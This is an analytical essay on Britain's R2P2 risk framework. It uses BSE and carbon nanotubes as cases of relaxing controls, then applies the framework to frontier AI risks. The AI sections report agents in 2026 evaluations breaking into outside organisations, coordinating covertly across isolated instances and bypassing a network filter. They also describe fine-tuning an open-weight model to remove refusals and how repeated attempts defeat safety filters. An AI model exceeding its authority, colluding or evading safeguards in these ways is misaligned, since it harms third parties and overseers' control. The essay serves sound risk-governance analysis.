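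The decision was the same across that wide range. If one more year of the rule, at £300 million, had prevented all two and a half cases, each would have cost £120 million to prevent, or 120 times the value that HSE placed on preventing a death in 2001. With 0.04 deaths, the cost rises to £7.5 billion for each death prevented, or 7,500 times that value. No disproportion factor in HSE's guidance comes close to either multiple. The change still increased the risk slightly, so a strict duty to maintain standards would have ruled it out.

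The Agency proposed to relax the rule in two stages. Tested cattle born after 1 August 1996, when the government had tightened the feed ban, would enter the food supply from January 2004, and older cattle might follow in July 2005. According to a paper published by the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, confirmed cases of BSE fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to 343 in 2004. The birth date was a good dividing line, since all but 25 of the 343 animals were born before August 1996.

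Soon after the Agency gave its advice, a survey of human tissue suggested that more people might develop vCJD than the model had assumed. The experts revised the last step of the assessment, which estimated human cases from infection in meat. In July 2004 the board confirmed its advice and added that ministers should keep the rule until an independent group was satisfied with the testing arrangements.

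Ministers were slower, and in May 2004 they were still considering the advice from the previous July, according to Hansard (2004), although they had already decided to keep cattle born before August 1996 out of food permanently. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, also wanted to exclude these older animals because BSE was more common among them. On 1 December 2004 the government announced that testing would replace the rule in the second half of 2005, according to eFeedLink's *UK To Introduce New Mad Cow Testing Regime* (2004). The government kept the main protection, which was to remove the tissues that carry most of the infection. Just Food reported an official estimate that removing them eliminated more than 99% of the infectivity in cattle.

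The delay gave the experts time to take the tissue survey into account, but it cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ministers could have reduced that cost by admitting the younger cattle on schedule and delaying only the second stage.

The government reduced the list of banned tissues much later. On 29 May 2025 the World Organisation for Animal Health recognised England, Wales and Scotland as having a negligible risk of BSE. Abattoirs may now sell the backbones of cattle over thirty months old and several parts of the intestine, but must still remove the skull, brain, eyes and spinal cord from animals over twelve months.

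Monitoring remains necessary because scientists do not know how many people carry the vCJD infection. *Evidence for more cost-effective surveillance options for bovine spongiform encephalopathy* cites a survey of human appendix tissue which suggested that 493 people per million, or about 1 in 2,000, carry the abnormal protein without symptoms. Many of these carriers may never fall ill, but they would far outnumber the people vCJD has killed.

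### Carbon nanotubes

The government could relax its BSE controls because the disease declined and scientists could measure the decline. HSE has not had comparable evidence for carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon that manufacturers add to plastics and electronics. An early HSE review found no information on how much UK workers were breathing in, according to CORDIS's *Nanoparticle exposure risk inadequately assessed, concludes health and safety review*.

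Some nanotubes are shaped like asbestos fibres and, like them, stay in the lungs of laboratory animals. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected several materials into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused marked inflammation and small nodules of cells, much as long asbestos fibres did. Short or tangled nanotubes caused little or no inflammation.

HSE responded in March 2009 with a leaflet, reprinted in Nanowerk's *UK body cautions about carbon nanotubes* (2009). HSE acknowledged that the experiment did not prove that nanotubes cause the same diseases as asbestos and that the finding applied only to long, thin ones. It still recommended precaution for all nanotubes "unless sound documented evidence is available" on the hazards of inhaling them. Firms that could not avoid using nanotubes were to enclose the work or do it in a fume cupboard with a high-efficiency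 filter, keep the material damp where possible and limit the number of workers exposed. HSE also suggested labelling containers "Caution: substance not yet fully tested".

In the leaflet, HSE improved on R2P2 by naming the kind of evidence that could end the precaution. But HSE did not specify what result would be good enough, who should carry out the studies or when it would review the precaution. The Edinburgh study could not settle the matter, because the mice were injected with nanotubes, whereas workers inhale them.

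As more evidence appeared, HSE extended its guidance in *Using nanomaterials at work* (2013), which covers all manufactured nanomaterials and points out where nanotubes and similar durable fibres need different treatment. *Nanomaterials*, from Northern Ireland's regulator HSENI, takes the same graded approach, recommending precaution for nanomaterials in general and stricter control for these fibres. HSENI cites emerging evidence that some of the fibres cause lung inflammation and scarring, possibly irreversible, but says there is too little data on repeated exposure over many years. The condition in the 2009 leaflet therefore remains unmet for long-term harm.

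European regulators have gone further in separating dangerous nanotubes from others. The European Union's risk assessment committee agreed to a German proposal to classify multi-walled nanotubes, which are several cylinders nested inside one another, as substances that may cause cancer when inhaled (the National Law Review's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Harmonized Classification*). The proposal left out tubes less than 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, on the assumption that they tangle and so do not behave like asbestos. According to JD Supra, however, only tubes with an average width of 15 nanometres had produced negative results for mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos. For tubes between 15 and 30 nanometres, the exemption depends largely on the theory about tangling. The theory may well be right, but a regulator should record it as an assumption and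 have it tested.

### A procedure for relaxing a control

The two cases suggest six steps, most of which a regulator should take when it first imposes the control.

1. **State the assumption behind the control.** For nanotubes, HSE assumed that any of them might be harmful to inhale until someone showed otherwise. Reviewers need a statement like this to know what they are testing.
2. **Name the evidence that would change it.** For one type of nanotube, this might be a two-year inhalation study in rats, at doses comparable to those in workplaces, that finds no scarring or tumours. The regulator should also say what result would make it tighten the control. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the results afterwards.
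3. **Assign someone to produce the evidence.** ILGRA's presumption would give this task to the manufacturer. Since the manufacturer gains from a reassuring result, somebody else should check it, as the Veterinary Laboratories Agency did by building a second model of BSE.
4. **Fix a review date.** If the date arrives and the evidence does not, the control stays, and the regulator has to explain publicly why nobody has done the work.
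5. **Relax in steps.** The regulator should begin where the risk is lowest, as with cattle born after July 1996, and keep other controls in place in case its estimate is wrong.
6. **Keep monitoring.** With a slow disease, counting victims would reveal a mistake decades too late, so the regulator needs an earlier sign, such as infected cattle. It should decide beforehand how many would make it restore the control.

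Monitoring can be cheap. For example, HSENI tells employers to keep a record of everyone who works with nanomaterials, even though no medical test can yet detect harm from them. If a disease appears in 20 years, researchers will be able to find the people who were exposed.

### How many clean results are enough

Under paragraph 94, a lack of evidence of harm is informative only after a persistent and thorough search. Simple statistics can show how thorough the search must be.

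Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of a harmful event, and *n* independent trials produce none. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

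| Trials with no harmful event | 95% upper bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Supporting a claim that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful event. The bound is an upper limit rather than a best estimate, so the true probability may be far lower or even zero. A single harmful event in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting the same claim would then take about 47,000 trials.

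These numbers are hard to meet for the risks in R2P2. To show directly that a workplace hazard kills fewer than 1 in 10,000 people a year, a regulator could follow 3,000 workers for ten years and find no deaths from that hazard. Showing that the risk is broadly acceptable, at 1 in a million a year, would require the same result among 300,000 workers over the same period.

A large number of trials can still mislead if the test misses harmful events or the trials aren't independent. If a test detects only half of the harmful events, it requires 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. If 30,000 cattle come from 300 herds, and each herd is either all infected or all clean because its animals share feed, there are only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

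The trials also have to last long enough. Millions of people in Britain had eaten beef by 1989 without falling ill, but hardly any of them could be counted as clean results, because too little time had passed for illness to appear. The same problem affects nanotubes if they cause cancer as slowly as asbestos does.

Regulators can seldom justify relaxing a control on a rare harm by counting victims alone. The team that reviewed the thirty-month rule instead used tests on cattle to estimate how much infection would reach food, then estimated how many people it would harm. The cattle tests provided far more data than the few human cases. The estimate of human harm was weaker because it relied more on assumptions, and the team had to revise it because of the tissue survey.

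### Controls kept too long and dropped too soon

A control can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. After BSE, Britain restricted the use of animal protein in feed for all farm animals, not just cattle. According to the Scottish Government, an expert committee was reassured by assessments of a plan to relax some of these restrictions, provided that other key controls stayed in place. Defra's *Livestock feed controls review for England and Wales* (2025) reports that Defra and the Welsh Government intended to make the changes after a consultation that drew 736 responses. They decided not to when the UK government announced plans to align with European Union rules.

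Trade concerns also briefly prolonged the controls on cattle tissue in 2025. The June version of the Food Standards Agency's *BSE Negligible Risk Status* (2025) explains that businesses agreed to keep removing the newly permitted tissues because the European Union had not yet recognised Britain's lower risk. The EU recognised it on 4 November, and the note's November version let exporters change this practice from 24 November. Access to a large market may be a good reason to keep a control, but the regulator should then give that reason and stop presenting the control as a safety measure.

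Some leftover controls do no harm. For example, cattle born before August 1996 are still banned from food, but any survivor would now be at least 30 years old, so the ban costs farmers almost nothing. Regulators should first review the controls that are still expensive.

The opposite mistake is to drop a control because it is expensive and then describe the decision as a finding about safety. The government avoided this mistake with the thirty-month rule, which had been expensive for years when the government replaced it after the risk had fallen. Ministers could have made the same argument about cost in 1997, but they knew much less then about how many infected cattle were reaching abattoirs.

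Reviewers can look for this mistake by asking what has changed since the control began. If only the cost has risen, the gross disproportion test may still support relaxing it. The regulator should then admit that it is accepting more risk to save money, and estimate how much more risk. Otherwise ministers and the public will get the kind of softened assessment that Phillips criticised over BSE.

Cost pressure is harder to notice when a regulator relaxes controls gradually. If ten successive changes each increase a risk by 30%, none looks alarming, but together they multiply it by almost 14. At each review, the regulator should therefore compare the proposed controls with the original ones as well as the current ones. It should also check which other controls the assessment relies on. One group of experts might approve a change to animal feed, assuming that abattoirs will keep removing dangerous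 tissue, while another approves a shorter list of tissues to remove, assuming that feed controls will stay the same. Each assessment could be sound on its own, but nobody would have assessed the two changes together.

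## Whether frontier AI risks fit HSE's test for precaution

HSE already regulates some uses of AI. According to its policy statement, *AI and HSE's regulatory remit*, its role covers AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it inspects, and AI in machinery and equipment that firms make or supply for use at work. Employers have the same duties under the 1974 Act whatever technology they use. A chemical company that lets an AI system advise its control room must assess the risks, including cyber security risks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable.

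HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk "is no longer novel" and firms manage it like any other. It plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI, and research into how relying on AI affects people's performance in major hazard industries. At its board meeting in January, HSE (2026) noted that its inspectors were alert to duty holders' use of AI.

The statement does not cover a developer's decision to train or release a frontier model. The 1974 Act arguably could, because training a model in a London office is a work activity that may affect the public. In paragraphs 65 and 66 of R2P2, HSE described pressure to protect the public where no other part of government had the power to do so, even at golf courses and pop concerts. But HSE claims no such role over AI developers. Most of the leading developers also have their headquarters abroad, and HSE accepted in 2001 that some new risks, such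 as those from releasing genetically modified organisms, need international action.

Applying R2P2 to frontier models therefore means using HSE's reasoning without the inspectors, courts and legal duties that make firms act on it.

### Three hazards and two conditions

HSE's test asks whether there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and whether the science is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. Three hazards that people often associate with frontier models give different answers:

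| Hazard | Basis for expecting serious harm | Too uncertain for ordinary assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Mainly a causal hypothesis | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Evidence for intrusions, a hypothesis for disasters | Only for the rarest and worst attacks |
| Agents acting outside their authority | Evidence for the behaviour, a hypothesis for serious harm | Yes |

The concern about biological weapons is that a model could give attackers expertise they lack. They would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent effectively. Reviewers can examine each of these steps, so this is the kind of hypothesis HSE accepts.

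In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. It later killed people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve agent. Its failure with biological weapons suggests that lack of skill can stop a determined group. But the cult had money and trained scientists, so it may have lacked practical experience that written advice cannot supply. Experiments could test this, though the one randomised trial of AI help for novices in a laboratory used AI models from mid-2025.

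Another analogy could suggest that the risk is low, since textbooks and search engines also give people information about biology and have not caused a wave of attacks. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between BSE and scrapie. It assumes that the new hazard works like the old one, but a textbook cannot look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

The uncertainty condition clearly holds, because there is no series of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate a rate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by deciding to release a system. They also call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable", so the company could not have much confidence in such a figure.

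For cyber attack, the good reason to believe serious harm might occur comes mostly from evidence. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations.

What counts as serious harm is less obvious. The 1974 Act protects health and safety, so HSE's version of the test would not cover an attack that caused only financial loss. AI researchers often use a wider definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes one proposal that counts billions of dollars in damage as catastrophic, as well as thousands of deaths. Anyone applying HSE's test to AI would first have to decide whether financial damage alone counts as serious harm.

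The uncertainty condition applies differently to two parts of the hazard. Fraud and ransomware are common enough for police and insurers to count, so an analyst could estimate, with wide confidence limits, how much worse AI is making them. HSE would treat this as an ordinary assessment with poor data. An attack that cut off a region's electricity for weeks is much harder to assess, because there are few precedents and the outcome depends partly on whether the defenders have good AI systems too.

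R2P2 says that when analysts use data on past accidents, they should check whether the sample is too narrow or the period too short, and question any assumption that accidents will continue at a constant rate while technology changes. This warning also applies to extrapolating from common attacks to rare ones. A count of attacks from 2020 to 2024 would fail all these checks if it were used to estimate what current models might do.

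Cyber attacks and biological weapons also differ from most of HSE's hazards, such as cracks in pressure vessels, because they involve hostile people who look for ways around safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard which stopped 99% of last year's attempts will stop 99% of next year's. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally kept arguments about safety separate from arguments about security.

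### What the 2026 incidents establish

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little supervision. Until recently, the fear that agents would exceed their authority was based largely on theory and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

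METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

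The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

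These reports are direct evidence that agents from more than one developer can act outside the limits set for them. They are much weaker evidence of serious harm in HSE's sense, because the reported damage was to computer systems. For deaths to result, a similar agent would have to gain access to something like a hospital network or a power grid, and nobody would have to stop it in time. This is still a hypothesis, but it has fewer untested steps than the one about biological weapons. OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents makes it more plausible that such an agent would not be stopped in time.

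The July cases happened in cyber evaluations, where testers set models hacking tasks. An agent that books deliveries for a shop may never do anything similar, which is a good reason not to apply the July figures to ordinary use. The good-reason condition can still be met, because it does not require harm to be likely.

The uncertainty condition holds because nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents. That would require a complete list of the runs in which something went wrong and the number of comparable runs in which nothing did. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract publicity. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but the result may change with the task, tools and instructions, and may be out of date when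 the next model appears.

Some of what went wrong in July looks more like ignorance than uncertainty. If the people who designed the evaluation took the agents' isolation for granted, they had no reason to ask what hundreds of agents might do together. Showing the design to outsiders, which is HSE's remedy for ignorance, might have helped them in a way that a more precise estimate of how one agent behaves would not.

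### Good practice, evidence and independent experts

HSE's procedure also relies on arrangements that usually go unstated, such as good practice, which spares most firms from weighing cost against risk themselves. Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI developers, unlike those in other industries, have no established standards from which to derive safety requirements. Ziosi and colleagues add that many of the controls are recent and some have no sustained record in real use.

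This gap does not rule out HSE's method, because creating good practice is part of HSE's job. HSE is now doing this for robots that work alongside people. *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026) announces an HSE project with the government's Regulatory Innovation Office and two industry partners to write practical guidance, combining what companies have learned with HSE's regulatory expertise. A similar project for frontier models would have less experience to draw on, and its guidance might need revising with every new generation of models.

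The lack of a regulator that can demand evidence is a bigger problem. In high-hazard industries, HSE can require a safety case, a document in which the duty holder explains the hazards and how it controls them. Nobody in Britain can demand one from an AI developer before it releases a model. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on developers' cooperation.

Developers have begun to write safety cases voluntarily. Feakins and colleagues criticise the existing approach, in which developers often concentrate on the moment of release and argue that a system is safe because testers have not found it doing anything dangerous. Aircraft engineers instead base their argument for safety on decisions made throughout the design, and flight tests are only one part of it. The criticism is close to HSE's rule that a lack of evidence of harm is informative only after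 a thorough search.

HSE relies on outside researchers, advisory committees and peer review, and sets aside some research funding for unsolicited ideas. In AI, much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, although METR's investigation shows that independent experts do exist. Outsiders also cannot repeat an experiment on a model its developer has not released. Peer reviewers can still check the reasoning in a developer's report, but they have to take many of the results on trust.

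### Whether AI raises societal concerns

Frontier AI has most of the features that HSE associates with societal concerns. The worst outcomes could kill many people at once, and most people have no experience to help them judge the danger. The developers and their investors receive much of the profit, while people who never use the models share the risk. HSE also observed in R2P2 that people increasingly cannot avoid some modern risks, and someone who refuses to use AI is no safer from an AI-assisted cyber attack on the local hospital.

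Surveys suggest that the British public wants AI to be regulated. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% of people in the UK would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. Nearly nine in ten thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

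However, much of the survey was about particular uses, such as facial recognition and driverless cars. Someone who wants rules for those may have no opinion about biological weapons. HSE's definition depends more on how society would react to an event than on survey answers. The July breach offers some evidence of that reaction, because it led a US senator to open an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An attack that killed people would almost certainly provoke a stronger reaction than this attack on computer systems did.

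Under R2P2, this concern would justify giving more weight to the consequences of an AI disaster than to its likelihood, but it would not make up for a missing causal explanation. If most people came to fear that chatbots emit harmful radiation, that would be a reason to publish the evidence, but the good-reason condition would still not be met.

### How much reduction is enough

If frontier AI risks meet the test, someone has to decide when a developer has done enough to reduce them. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several rules for deciding this, and some resemble ALARP.

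While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the European Commission's draft required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament preferred a test of reasonableness that took cost into account. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) supported the Parliament, arguing that a rule ignoring cost is unworkable and encourages firms to hide the point at which they stop reducing risks.

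Their evidence came from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, and a later version of the standard excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that they did not know when a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider cost to do so in a separate document. This is a strong argument for a test that considers cost openly, such as gross disproportion, because firms will consider cost anyway and a regulator can challenge only reasoning it can see.

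The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", which is closer to the Commission's draft. These provisions were not written specifically for frontier models, so the argument applies to those models only by analogy.

Feakins and colleagues briefly apply ALARP directly to frontier AI. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty because it allows a developer to go ahead if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

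ALARP alone cannot settle how much a developer should spend on reducing the risk. If the risk is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer could never stop spending. The calculation works only if the harm is finite, and the result then depends on the probability. If a model has a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 deaths a year. At HSE's current value of about £2.26 million for each death prevented, avoiding that loss is worth about £18 million a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, avoiding it is worth about £18 billion a year. Neither figure includes the later generations who would never be born.

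ALARP also applies only after someone has decided that the risk is tolerable. If a model had a 1 in a billion chance per year of killing everyone, the risk to each individual would be far inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. But HSE has a separate limit for single events that kill many people, which is once in 5,000 years for 50 deaths. If that limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, 8 billion deaths would be tolerable only once in 800 billion years, and the model's risk would be 800 times the limit. HSE never meant its criterion to apply to events this large, but the example shows that a developer could call the same risk trivial or intolerable depending on which limit it used, so the developer should not choose the limit.

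Koessler and colleagues, who list ALARP as one possible criterion among several, concentrate on thresholds. A risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. A capability threshold states what a model must be able to do before its developer needs stronger safeguards. They recommend using both in sequence:

1. Society, ideally through a regulator, decides how much risk is acceptable.
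2. Analysts map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. They use this map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too great, and which safeguards would reduce it again.
4. The developer tests its models mainly against that level of ability.

The advantage is that a developer can test what a model can do much more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a disaster. But this moves the uncertainty to the third step, where analysts have to guess how much ability is dangerous. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also warn that strict limits may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A chemical company facing a cost-benefit test would have the same temptation.

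Two years later, the question was still open. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which indicate that harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who wants to attack whom. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high uncertainty. One alternative they mention is to test each option against many plausible futures and prefer one that works acceptably in most, which is similar to ILGRA's use of several scenarios.

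Their most serious criticism concerns "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to some starting point. Developers choose different starting points, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. The total risk can then build up in small steps, as it can when a regulator gradually relaxes controls. R2P2's fixed limits on tolerable risk would reveal this drift if anyone could measure AI risk well enough to apply them.

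### The case against borrowing the test

HSE applies its test to other people's activities, but an AI developer that borrowed it would be deciding whether its own product might be dangerous, how bad a case to assume and how much safety is worth paying for. It could reach the convenient answer at each point without breaking any rule, for example by dismissing a causal hypothesis as speculative or claiming that its evaluations have made the uncertainty manageable. British officials misjudged BSE in similar ways even though they were not beef sellers, and a company with billions of pounds at stake has a stronger motive to favour the convenient answer.

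A defender of R2P2 could point out that a developer which publishes its reasoning at least gives critics something to attack. But outside critics can only hope that the developer acts on their criticism, whereas HSE can act on it directly. The objection is therefore persuasive against developers using the test on their own, but not against a regulator using it, and the test does separate the three hazards sensibly.

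Even with a regulator, it would be hard to decide whether to withhold a frontier model. The same skill that finds a weakness in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it, so withholding the model may increase the risk that the decision was meant to reduce. R2P2 requires HSE to compare such effects, but the comparison is harder here than with a solvent, because the benefit and the danger come from the same ability.

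### The EU's code of practice

The EU has gone some way towards putting an outsider in charge. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers all three hazards considered here, along with harmful manipulation. The chapter also recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, a condition close to HSE's uncertainty condition.

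A developer that signs the safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what its models can do, and explain when the risk in each tier is acceptable. It then has to add a safety margin that allows for three sources of error:

- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's abilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do.
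- The safeguards may not work as well as expected, for example because users find ways around them.

If the risk is not acceptable with the margin included, the developer must take further measures, which may include restricting or withdrawing the model. The code also generally requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a suitable evaluator.

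Ziosi and colleagues explain that the code counts a model's "affordances", such as its tools and access, as sources of risk in addition to its abilities, whereas many companies' own frameworks address them less systematically. This matters for agents because the damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach.

The code requires an appropriate margin but does not specify its size. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of the tasks in a test of laboratory skills. The developer thinks its testers may have missed 10 percentage points of the model's ability, and that better tools could soon add another 5. If it allows for both in full, it will apply the tier at 35%. If it thinks the two are unlikely to occur together, it might choose 39%, for the same reason that multiplying every safety factor exaggerated the danger of the solvent.

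A model that scores 37% would need stronger safeguards under one margin but not the other. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore make different decisions and both claim to follow the code. Each would have to justify its margin to the Commission, which can request documents and evaluate the model itself.

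## Defining a plausible worst case for a frontier AI model

If nobody can estimate the risks of a frontier model, its developer or regulator has to decide how bad a case to plan for. R2P2's credible scenarios cover a wide range, so a developer needs something more specific. One option is the plausible worst case, the most harmful scenario for which someone can give a reasoned causal account. The phrase is not HSE's, but the idea fits R2P2's framework. HSE (2025) is republishing that framework as web pages and does not intend to change its principles.

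British emergency planners use a similar tool, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is a severe but believable version of a risk that leaves out the most unlikely extremes. It gives hospitals and councils something definite to prepare for. It suits AI less well, because a regulator also has to decide whether a model should be available at all. Planners who focus on a single scenario can also overlook a different accident, as happened with the explosion at Buncefield, and the word "reasonable" does not specify how unlikely an extreme must be before they exclude it.

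HSE's rules on scenarios and hypothetical people suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the hazard.
2. Define the hypothetical users.
3. Assume that the model is as capable as the tests allow.
4. Decide how much credit its safeguards receive.
5. Set a limit on the consequences.
6. Record what the scenario leaves out, and why.

### The hazard and the users

"Biological risk" is too broad a hazard to assess, because nobody could say what evidence would rule it out. An assessor can test for a narrower one, such as a model helping someone without laboratory training do the practical work of making a biological weapon.

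Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers identify hazards and hazardous events before they assess and control the risks. A developer that started from its existing tests would miss any hazard those tests didn't cover. The list of hazards has to include those from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

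The assessor then describes who is using the model. HSE's hypothetical people are normally the ones exposed to a hazard, whereas a hypothetical AI user may be the one who causes the harm. The method still works, and an assessor might begin with these four users:

| Hazard | Hypothetical user | Fixed assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | A novice | No laboratory training, but a year to work on it full time |
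| Help with biological weapons | A scientist from another specialism | Has a laboratory and can spot many of the model's mistakes |
| Cyber attack | A skilled criminal group | Can retrain a model and spend several million pounds |
| Agents acting outside their authority | A careless business | Gives an agent wide access and checks its work once a day |

Each hazard also needs a hypothetical victim, such as a patient in intensive care when a hospital's computers fail.

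HSE fixes a hypothetical person's exposure in advance, regardless of how briefly real workers are exposed to the hazard. A developer that did the same could not dismiss a danger because its average customer uses the model for ten minutes a day. The developer could also compare its hypothetical users with its real users, and add a new hypothetical user if some real ones are more skilled or persistent than it assumed.

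The most detailed hypothetical user in AI so far comes from an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It examined gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters OpenAI planned to publish. Anyone can run and alter such an "open-weight" model. The hypothetical user is an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist training data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption keeps the scenario realistic, because an attacker who could build one would gain little from gpt-oss.

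### The top of what testing supports

A model's ordinary test score is a poor guide to its worst case, because a determined user may get it to do more than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues therefore acted as the attacker, training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber security and to stop it refusing dangerous requests. They then compared it with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

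The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. The additional training made little difference in cyber security. Every model failed every exercise on simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints.

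OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish the model.

The study is a good example of testing for the upper limit of a model's ability, but its conclusion depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the high level. OpenAI had already treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level in biology. If o3 was only just below it, a model that performs about as well as o3 has little margin. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and limited training data, so a real attacker might get more out of the model.

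The comparison with other open-weight models is harder to interpret. The researchers did not give those models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is a cautious error when estimating how much the model adds to existing risk. But a small addition can still be too much if the existing risk is already too high. Wallace and colleagues recognise that small additions from successive open-weight releases could build up.

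Such comparisons help developers less under HSE's rules. When HSE judges whether a firm has reduced a risk far enough, it starts from the firm's present situation or, where that is not possible, from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as good practice. It does not suggest starting from the danger of a competitor's product.

The study also reports only test scores. It estimates the most an attacker could get the model to do, but not how many people the attacker could harm.

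### Credit for safeguards

Safeguards should count in the scenario only as far as evidence supports their effectiveness against the hypothetical user. Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests should count for almost nothing, because users can undo that training. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals on unsafe requests to nearly zero while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The developer also has few ways to intervene once people have copied the model.

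A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can claim more credit, because it can block requests and suspend users. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the developer suspends the attacker after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. The developer therefore needs evidence about the filter's success rate, how quickly it detects persistent users, and whether those users can open new accounts.

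A model can also be much more dangerous in cyber security scenarios that allow many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their altered model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker might manage that many when searching public software for weaknesses, but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

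An assessor should describe the scenario first without safeguards and then with them, crediting the safeguards only as far as the evidence supports. Readers can then see how much of the claimed safety comes from the model's limited ability and how much from controls that might fail. The two can also change at different rates, since someone can find a new way round a filter overnight.

### Where the consequences stop

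The assessor next has to decide how much harm follows if the user succeeds. The assessor can limit the guesswork by ending the scenario at an event that is clearly dangerous. Koessler and colleagues point out that severity can refer to a potentially harmful event, such as someone acquiring a biological weapon, as well as to deaths or economic damage. Biologists and security experts can then judge whether the model makes that event possible without having to agree on how many people would die.

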